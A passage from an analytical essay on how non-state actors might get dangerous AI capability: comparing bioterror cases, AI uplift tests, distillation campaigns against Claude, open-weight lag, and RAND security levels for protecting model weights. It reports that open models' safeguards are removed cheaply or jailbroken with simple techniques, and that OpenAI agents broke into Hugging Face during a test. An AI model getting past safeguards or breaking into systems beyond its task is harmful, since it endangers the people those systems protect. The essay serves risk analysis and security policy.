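Outside reviewers found the science weaker than the department had suggested. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere. The committee concluded that the available scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not examine the rest of the case, such as the emails and the late nights, and took no view on anyone's guilt.

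In the Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches*, the FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone and that the whole investigation pointed to Ivins. Three years later GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a review by Congress's audit office, criticised the FBI for not measuring the uncertainty in its genetic evidence. It too took no position on the FBI's conclusion. CBS News' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) reported that experts, including many of Ivins's former co-workers, were still arguing over whether he could have made and posted the spores.

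Whether or not Ivins was guilty, whoever posted the letters probably got the bacteria from a laboratory, directly or through someone else. The National Research Council agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists first isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and then shared among laboratories. The Justice Department knew of no natural outbreak of the strain since then.

If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins sent the letters, a rule against working alone would have hindered him, as it would have hindered several of the insiders who stole nuclear material. Inventory checks would have been less useful than they are for uranium, because bacteria multiply and the inventory can balance even after a theft. Model weights pose a similar problem, since a thief can copy them and leave the original file in place.

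### What the two cases can and cannot support

At first sight, the comparison strongly supports the claim that seizing is the main danger. Aum Shinrikyo had a billion dollars and hundreds of technical staff but failed to make a biological weapon, while one man with access to a laboratory apparently made one alone.

Aum Shinrikyo's attempt and the 2001 anthrax letters are the only two cases Bleek knows of in which non-state actors tried to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and one more could change the conclusions drawn from them. Aum's biological weapons effort also failed partly because of its own mistakes, some of which a more careful group might avoid.

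Aum's sarin also fits the claim poorly. The cult made a nerve agent and killed 20 people with it in two attacks, four times as many as died from the anthrax letters. The insider needed far fewer resources but did not do more harm. Still, the sarin was only a partial success. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2026, notes that Aum killed few people in a crowded, enclosed space despite its money and scientists. He also cites the Islamic State, which at one point ruled more people than live in New York City but made only weak mustard gas. These cases suggest that a group can build a chemical weapon and still fall well short of mass destruction.

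The anthrax letters do not show what an unskilled thief could have done, because the sender, on the Justice Department's account, was Ivins, who had decades of experience as well as access. The National Research Council found that if the spores came from the flask, they would have needed further laboratory work, so theft alone would not have been enough. The committee reached no firm conclusion about how much skill that work required. Someone who stole model weights would have less left to do, because the file already contains the finished model.

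Aum was not purely a case of building either. It tried to steal an anthrax strain from a laboratory before a sympathiser supplied the vaccine strain. Members broke into a Mitsubishi factory to look for weapons documents, and the cult recruited soldiers and police officers. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, military insiders warned the cult of a police raid planned for 20 March 1995, and the cult attacked the subway in response. Aum used whichever method seemed feasible, and other groups may do the same.

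### Whether AI can supply the missing know-how

Aum's biologists lacked experience more than money, so an AI model that could stand in for an experienced colleague would remove one of the main obstacles to building a weapon. Bergen describes a test, published in July 2026, in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the testers considered real assistance with making such a weapon or planning an attack. He also cites a June 2026 warning from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind that some systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures.

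Those results cover more than textbook knowledge. Much of what novices learn from colleagues is why an experiment failed, and models have become good at explaining such failures. With that help, someone in Endo's position might have realized much sooner that his work was failing.

However, both results concern the quality of answers and do not show how many novices could carry out the work. A correct explanation does not provide practical skill or a suitable laboratory, and CSIS still lists tacit knowledge, laboratory facilities and materials among the major constraints on biological terrorism. AI has therefore probably supplied part of the missing knowledge, and people who already have some practical training are likely to gain the most. A model also could not have stopped Aum's leaders from telling Asahara what he wanted to hear.

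This makes building easier, but it gives little reason to think that seizing is the main danger, because the testers got their answers by asking the models questions, without stealing or breaking into anything.

### Why most terrorists may want neither route

Another objection is that few terrorists want exotic weapons. CSIS regards most groups as cautious about new methods and says few have shown much interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. Even very violent organisations have supporters they do not want to infect. Broekaert and Clarke similarly conclude from the history of terrorist innovation that groups tend to adopt technology that is cheap, simple and already on sale.

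Simple weapons have also been deadlier. Bergen notes that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did.

In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (September 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and done too little about guns and explosives, where AI is most likely to help terrorists. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people by his count, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. He attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. If AI helped ordinary attackers close even part of that gap, they would kill many more people with conventional weapons.

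Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher whose work Bergen describes, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that the group had already used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of these uses involved weapons of mass destruction. CSIS cites an Indian charge sheet that reportedly alleges that the main suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi had consulted ChatGPT and YouTube about making a rocket.

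The objection is persuasive for most terrorists but much weaker for the worst attacks, because it depends on the attacker having a political aim and supporters to lose. CSIS itself makes an exception for cults and for nihilistic individuals who want mass death or the collapse of society. Kallenborn and Ackerman add extreme environmentalists, such as the group RISE, which wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a chosen few. They find it somewhat reassuring that a group needs a shared ideology and that few ideologies call for this. Lone individuals can have almost any motive but have lacked the means. Capable AI could change that by doing some of the work that used to require a group. Danzig compared the risk from cults to Russian roulette, since most turn out to be harmless but a few do not.

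The objection also leaves out people who are not terrorists in the usual sense. Ivins allegedly wanted to rescue his research programme, so a preference for proven weapons would not have led him to use a gun. Criminals who want money have no use for anthrax or sarin, but they could profit greatly from a model that is good at breaking into computers.

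## Getting a model of one's own by training, distilling or downloading

Instead of seizing a model that is good at breaking into computers, a criminal could train one from scratch, distil one from a stronger model's answers, or download one that a developer has published. Training a leading model costs more than almost any criminal or militant group could pay. Distilling costs much less, though it still takes chips and some skill. Downloading is free, and it is neither seizing nor building, because someone else built the model and gave it away.

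### The cost of training from scratch

Developers train a large model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a vast collection of text and other data. In post-training, developers refine it with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. A published training cost usually covers only the final run and leaves out salaries and earlier experiments.

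DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how much these omissions matter. In its technical report, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

Pre-training used 2,048 chips for just under two months. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and experiments from the $5.6 million total. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, three American security agencies wrote in September 2026 that the total also excludes the cost of data DeepSeek gained by distilling other companies' models. The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating a successful run with everything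 already in place, but it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would pay.

The leading American companies spend far more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. It estimated that less than half of that went to the final training runs of OpenAI's released models, and most of the rest to experiments. A newcomer who already knew which methods worked could skip many of those experiments, but developers guard that knowledge closely.

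A few militant and criminal groups have had large sums to spend. Aum Shinrikyo had a billion dollars. The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation in London estimated that Islamic State took in between about $1 billion and $1.9 billion in 2014, when it was seizing whole cities. The ransomware gang Conti took at least $180 million from its victims in 2021, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis. Any of the three could have paid for DeepSeek's final training run. Aum or Islamic State might also have afforded DeepSeek's chips by giving up much of what else they did, but none of the three could have matched OpenAI's spending.

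Money would not have been the only obstacle. Thousands of specialised chips need a building with an industrial power supply, which is hard to hide. Renting the chips leaves records with a cloud company, which can close the account. Aum dismantled everything when threatened with a raid, but a group in the middle of a two-month training run could not easily do that. The group would also need engineers who had trained large models before. Without them, it might end up with a useless model, much as Aum's biologists ended up with a useless liquid.

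Training a leading model from scratch is therefore about as unpromising for terrorists and criminals as claimed. It is a realistic option for well-funded companies, which also count as non-state actors. Costs fall as chips and methods improve, so a small group might one day be able to train a model that counts as dangerous today, though it could probably download a similar one sooner.

### What distillation transfers

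Distillation starts with a student model that can already read and write. The distiller prepares a large set of questions or tasks in one area, such as writing software, and sends them to the teacher. The distiller then discards the poor answers and trains the student on the rest until it tends to answer as the teacher did. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts to supply scores for reinforcement learning, or write new tasks for the student to practise on. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes all these uses. Anthropic also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, since AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones.

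Distillation can work with few examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing open-weight model on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model outscored an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. The model probably had most of the necessary knowledge already, and the examples taught it to reason at length before answering. Distillation works less well if the model being trained lacks the knowledge, because the answers cover only what the distiller thought to ask.

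Distillation mostly fails to copy the teacher model's safeguards to the student. Some safeguards, such as filters on requests, are separate programs that run on the teacher's servers. The teacher is also trained to refuse some requests, but its answers about software contain few refusals, so a student trained on them learns little about when to refuse. Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards.

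The same filters and refusals also limit what a distiller can take, because a teacher that refuses to write an attack provides no example to copy. This may explain an odd result from July 2026, when the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. The Decoder, a German technology news site, suggested that distillation might be the reason. This is plausible, but Moonshot's next model was much better at exploiting flaws only three months later, so more training easily overcame any such limit.

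### The Chinese distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. By its count, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges, each a question and its answer. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. It said all three had concentrated on what Claude did best, such as coding and using tools.

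Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network operated more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Most of the questions looked harmless on their own, but repetition exposed the campaigns, as tens of thousands of variations on the same request arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic said it had traced some of the traffic to individual researchers. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

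The American government then took up the complaint. In April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, warned federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were copying American models through proxy accounts. In September the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web reported that the agencies dated the campaigns to late 2024 and listed the American models each company had targeted. They accused Z.ai, for example, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies regarded distillation as the core of how these companies build models.

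None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. TechRadar reported that the embassy had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing took the protection of intellectual property seriously.

Most of the evidence comes from the accusers' own records, and the accusers have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it says the campaigns make those limits more necessary. Fortune (2026) questioned where standard industry practice begins. However, OpenAI and Google have also reported such campaigns, as the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate. The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is therefore fairly strong. It is less clear how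 much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, because a count of exchanges doesn't show how good the models would have been without them.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is not direction, so on this evidence the companies still count as non-state actors. They are, however, established developers with large research staffs. A group without a laboratory would find some parts of the work easy. The answers themselves are cheap. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, which is roughly what Anthropic charged for its largest public model early in 2026:

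16 million × 1,000 tokens × $25 per million tokens = $400,000

Long coding tasks would cost more, but under the same assumptions DeepSeek's share would be below $4,000. The resellers already have the accounts, and a small group could use a free open-weight model as its student. The group might also be harder to catch, because detection depends largely on volume and repetition.

Such a group could not easily distil a general-purpose model as strong as the teacher, because that takes a strong student model, much further training and people who can tell whether the training is working. Anthropic says that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. A small group could more realistically improve one skill in a model it had downloaded, but even that seems hardly worth the trouble when the companies that run large distillation campaigns publish the weights of the resulting models. Distillation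 therefore matters to terrorists and criminals mostly indirectly, because it may help open-weight developers keep up with the closed models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has been accused of distillation and is also a leading publisher of open weights. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot made the model by giving K3 much more post-training, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot reported that the model scored 65.7 percent on a test of AI agents that work through a computer's command line, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

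During this training Moonshot noticed that the model was also getting better at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Maier's (2026) summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company attributed some of this ability to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and some to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

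It then measured the difference on a test of its own, which used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for four models:

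| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they undid only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor, K3, so the released model is still far more dangerous than K3. Anyone who wanted a slightly better hacking model could also download DeepSeek's, so one developer's restraint achieves little while others publish equally capable models.

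Moonshot said it did not want open weights to push the limit of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argued that such abilities should spread gradually and that they help defenders, including people who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review. Maier considers this a serious argument, but notes that outsiders cannot check the key comparison with closed models because the test is internal.

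Moonshot achieved the jump from 33.3 to 90.5 percent without training a new model from scratch, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training. K3's weights have been free to download since July, so another group could in principle start from the same point and avoid the most expensive part of the work. It would still need expertise and a lot of computing power, though Moonshot has not published how much.

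### How far open models trail closed ones

The newest general measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from the machine learning researcher Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of AI ability to when the open model's weights became public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag based on data from Epoch AI.

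In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking alone, using short tasks and attacks against simulated company networks. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the company's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It finds that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

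| Source | What it measures | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Mozilla | General ability | Average of many | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
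| Fasano and colleagues | Building complete attacks | GLM-5.3 | About 5 months, and still slightly weaker |

These figures agree fairly well for such different tests, with most of the gaps between two and seven months. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025.

An open model's lag is smallest at release and grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka counts from the public release of closed models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The gap between open models and the models a thief could steal would be wider if the thief could reach a company's unreleased models.

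An average also hides sudden jumps. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest advances in hacking ability AISI had seen. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack against a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate, harder test, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while Z.ai's previous model had scored zero. Anthropic has a commercial reason to draw attention to a rival's risks, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3's hacking abilities highly in its own assessment, published twelve days earlier.

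### The cost of running a downloaded model

Using an open model is often cheaper than using a closed one. AISI compared the cost of having different models process 100 million tokens in a long attack on a simulated network. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for using a model that a company hosts, and that company can keep records and close accounts.

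An attacker who wants no such oversight needs private hardware, which takes more effort. The weights of Kimi K3 occupy 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast, and can run on machines with no connection to the internet. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill ten of them. In practice the attacker would probably use two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, a day would cost:

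16 chips × $3 × 24 hours ≈ $1,150

A ransomware gang could easily afford the servers, while a lone extremist might be able to afford them for a week or two. The servers could handle many requests at once, so a group that shared them would pay much less per attack. Smaller models need less hardware, but they are usually weaker.

Attackers may not have to set up the servers themselves. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects a black market in which criminals run open models and sell access to them, much as they already trade in malware and stolen passwords. He expects this to remove most of the technical difficulty for buyers.

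### How long the safeguards last

A developer that publishes weights can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Vonk puts the cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, little more than the estimated cost of running Kimi K3 for a day. One person can pay this and share the altered model freely with everyone else.

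Most attackers would not need to alter the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, and none of these techniques worked against the safeguarded Claude models. The non-profit SaferAI had earlier tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open models, but added that users who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong.

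Removing material from the training data should last longer, because the model then lacks some of the knowledge instead of merely refusing to use it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of a small model's training data from the start. The model resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the missing material, although it could still use such information when somebody supplied it. Moonshot's removals are probably less durable because it applied them after K3's pre-training. K3.1 Pro therefore still has whatever K3 had already learned, and a model that solves 81 percent of the tasks has little left to relearn. Hacking knowledge is also harder to separate from useful knowledge than biological weapons knowledge is, because finding a flaw in code takes much the same understanding as fixing one.

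### Whether a few months are worth seizing

The progress of open models raises a strong objection to the claim that seizing is the main danger. If an open model will match today's best closed models within about half a year, an attacker who seizes a closed model gets that capability only those few months earlier. The break-in is difficult, the attacker risks arrest, and access through a hijacked account may last only hours. A patient attacker can avoid these problems by waiting for the open model. Saxe makes the related point that in the weeks after GLM-5.2 appeared, attackers had an open model close to the frontier, while most defenders had no access to Mythos Preview. Many attackers don't need open weights at all. For example, Semafor, citing the New York Times, reported that the models Boko Haram used to plan attacks were mostly closed, and the group didn't need to steal any of them.

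The usual reply is that a lag of months matters most when a dangerous ability first appears. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months later GLM-5.3 gave everyone nearly the same ability, but by then defenders had been able to start repairs. A criminal with a stolen copy in April could have searched for the same flaws before anyone fixed them. AISI also describes the lag as a period in which defenders can prepare.

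How much the months are worth depends on how fast the defenders work. Let L be the lag in months before an open model can find the same flaws, and D the months that defenders need to repair them. A thief who takes the closed model on its first day has D months to attack. Someone who waits for the open model has D − L months, or none if the repairs are finished by then. The extra time that the theft provides is therefore the smaller of the two numbers:

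extra time from seizing = min(D, L)

Suppose L is five months. If a software company repairs its flaws in four months, the thief has four months to exploit them and the downloader has none. If a hospital takes a year to install its updates, the thief has twelve months and the downloader still has seven. The objection is therefore strongest for badly maintained systems, which criminals already prefer, while the reply is strongest for well-defended ones. This simple calculation assumes that the open copy is equally good and that defenders start work immediately, and neither is certain.

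The calculation is less reassuring for biological weapons. People can't be patched like software, and developing vaccines or stockpiling protective equipment can take years. D would then be much longer than L, and an attacker who waited for an open model would lose little. However, AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities, and open models' lag in biology could be longer or shorter. Developers could also agree to leave dangerous biological material out of open models more thoroughly than Moonshot left out hacking.

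The objection applies mainly to theft and hijacking, in which the attacker wants the model's abilities. It does not apply when an attacker subverts a bank's AI agent, because that gives access to the bank's accounts, which no download can provide. For theft and hijacking, the objection is persuasive enough to narrow the claim. Seizing a closed model offers a large advantage for a few months after a major advance, and a much smaller one the rest of the time. A company's newest, unreleased model therefore most needs protection, since it is worth far more to a thief than one that open models have already matched.

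### The case for open models as a defence

Open models also help people defend computer systems, and supporters of open models see this as a reason to keep publishing them. According to AISI, a hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to an AI company, adapt it to its own systems and rely on it to stay the same. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to a model's weights. Fasano and colleagues criticize GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but accept that its abilities can help defenders.

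A closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders, because analyzing an attack looks much like preparing one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were themselves closed models, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, credits a Chinese model with helping to stop the attack and argues that closed models are not inherently safer. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, from the AI newsletter The Batch, also disputes the view that open models are dangerous and that well-guarded closed models provide protection.

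Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally, though. A defender who finds a flaw still has to write a repair, test it and get every user to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one system without the repair. Open models help defenders most when they can act on what they find but don't qualify for a restricted programme such as Anthropic's. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may be in that position, and can now spend a few dollars to check it with a model not much weaker than the ones attackers use.

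## Stealing the weights of a closed model

A group that copied the weights of a company's newest model would have capabilities that downloadable models would not match for months, and the company could not cut off the group's access by changing a password. No theft of a finished frontier model is publicly known. Evidence about how hard such a theft would be comes mainly from experts' estimates, two leaks of less closely guarded models, and recent break-ins at companies that store or run other people's models.

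### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the terms now used to discuss weight theft come from a 2024 RAND study of how to protect weights. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including national security officials and senior staff of leading AI companies, and looked for real attacks on other computer systems that might also work against an AI developer. It listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories.

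Four of the nine categories of attack cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using other people's logins, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system. A fifth covers weaknesses particular to AI, including distillation. The other four are eavesdropping and similar ways into isolated networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the use of bribes, threats or planted employees. A company has to guard against all nine, because strong defences against one do not make up for weak defences against another, and even excellent software does not help if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly protected machine.

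RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their operational capacity (OC), and defined a security level to match each class. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up study for RAND, kept the same definitions:

| Class | Size of the operation | Budget | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
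| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with a state's resources | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
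| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, for years, with a state's resources | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

Non-state groups belong to the first three classes. An insider usually has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but starts with access. RAND put the two in the same class because robust protection against either requires similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

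Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 consists of common precautions such as a second proof of identity at login. At SL2 the company also keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them and tracks every copy. RAND warns that SL2 does not address threats from insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

SL3 is the first level that does. The company cuts the number of people with access to the weights, and the remaining staff work through software that lets them use the model but makes it hard to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also sets up two independent layers of security, assuming an attacker will get through one. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight. At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could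 yet reach that level.

### What RAND thought non-state groups could do

RAND asked its experts to score how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for all three non-state classes but higher for states. That leaves as many as 30 that the best criminals or insiders, at least, might manage.

This number makes theft look easier than it is. A high score means the attacker could complete one useful step, and a whole theft usually takes several. The experts also imagined an average technology company at SL1, and leading AI developers should be better protected. Each score also describes the most capable member of a class. OC3 contains both famous hacking gangs and terrorist organisations, so a high score may reflect what the gangs can do and be weak evidence of what the terrorists can do.

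In another way the scores understate the danger, because they apply to a single operation and many groups may try. Suppose that each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and that 20 groups make one attempt each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Real theft attempts are not independent, since a company that catches one intruder can fix the weakness before the next arrives. Still, a developer that many people want to rob needs a much better chance of stopping each of them than an unknown developer does.

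Criminals have often stolen from companies with large security budgets. RAND cites the theft of Microsoft source code in 2022 by Lapsus$, a loose group whose known members included British teenagers. It also cites an intrusion at the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed it.

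The experts agreed much more about non-state attackers than about states, and they generally regarded insiders as a serious risk. They also agreed fairly well on SL3, although some would have made it slightly stricter or looser. They disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible.

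By RAND's definitions, SL3 is the lowest level that would "likely" stop the non-state groups of 2024. That is a judgement by well-informed people, and it has never been publicly tested.

### The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model

RAND reported that at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. It cited press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

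Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted its terms. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then people all over the world had them, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. The leaker's name has never become public. In July 2023, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

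In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and users found that it came close to GPT-4 on some tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was one of his company's older models and said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help identify where a copy came from. A watermark may deter a leaker who knows about it, but it does not let the company retrieve a leaked file.

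Neither leak took much money or hacking skill. Mistral's leaker already had the file through work, and LLaMA's probably did too. Both leaks gave anyone permanent access to the weights. Letting outsiders use the models through an API, instead of sending them the weights, would have prevented both leaks.

But these cases are weak evidence of danger. The leakers seem to have wanted to share the models rather than misuse them, and neither model could give the kind of help with weapons or hacking that the strongest models now can. The leaks are better evidence of how fast weights spread once one copy gets out.

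### Whether anyone has stolen weights since

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) said that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two leaks are consistent with this if the leakers had received the files with permission. The statement became harder to defend in autumn 2026, after two break-ins at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 business customers.

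Fireworks disclosed the first break-in in early October. Its investigation later found that the intruders had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets are passwords and similar keys. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, describes the models more exactly as unfinished weights belonging to a few customers, in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). The intruders were a well-known criminal group that wanted money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). 杨 reports that they were looking for access to AI services to resell, so the weights may not have been their target.

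In the second break-in, on 23 and 24 October, intruders attacked an outside company that hosted Fireworks' development machines and moved from there into Fireworks. RAND's SL3 addresses this kind of weakness by requiring suppliers to be as secure as the company they serve.

This is the closest case to a confirmed theft of weights by a non-state group. Claims Journal quotes Fireworks as acknowledging that the models were affected, but that doesn't establish whether anyone copied them in usable form. Fireworks works largely with open-weight models, so many of the unfinished ones were probably adapted from models that anyone can download. As far as the public record shows, the statement by Bengio and colleagues still held in early December 2026 for the leading developers' finished models.

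That record is more reassuring about some thieves than others. RAND points out that the most skilled intruders usually go unnoticed for years and that victims keep many attacks secret. A state that had copied a model would keep quiet about it. Criminals have more reason to reveal themselves, because they make money by selling what they stole or threatening to publish it. The lack of any such sale or threat is therefore fairly good evidence that no gang has yet stolen a leading model. It is weaker evidence about a terrorist group or a lone insider with no wish to sell.

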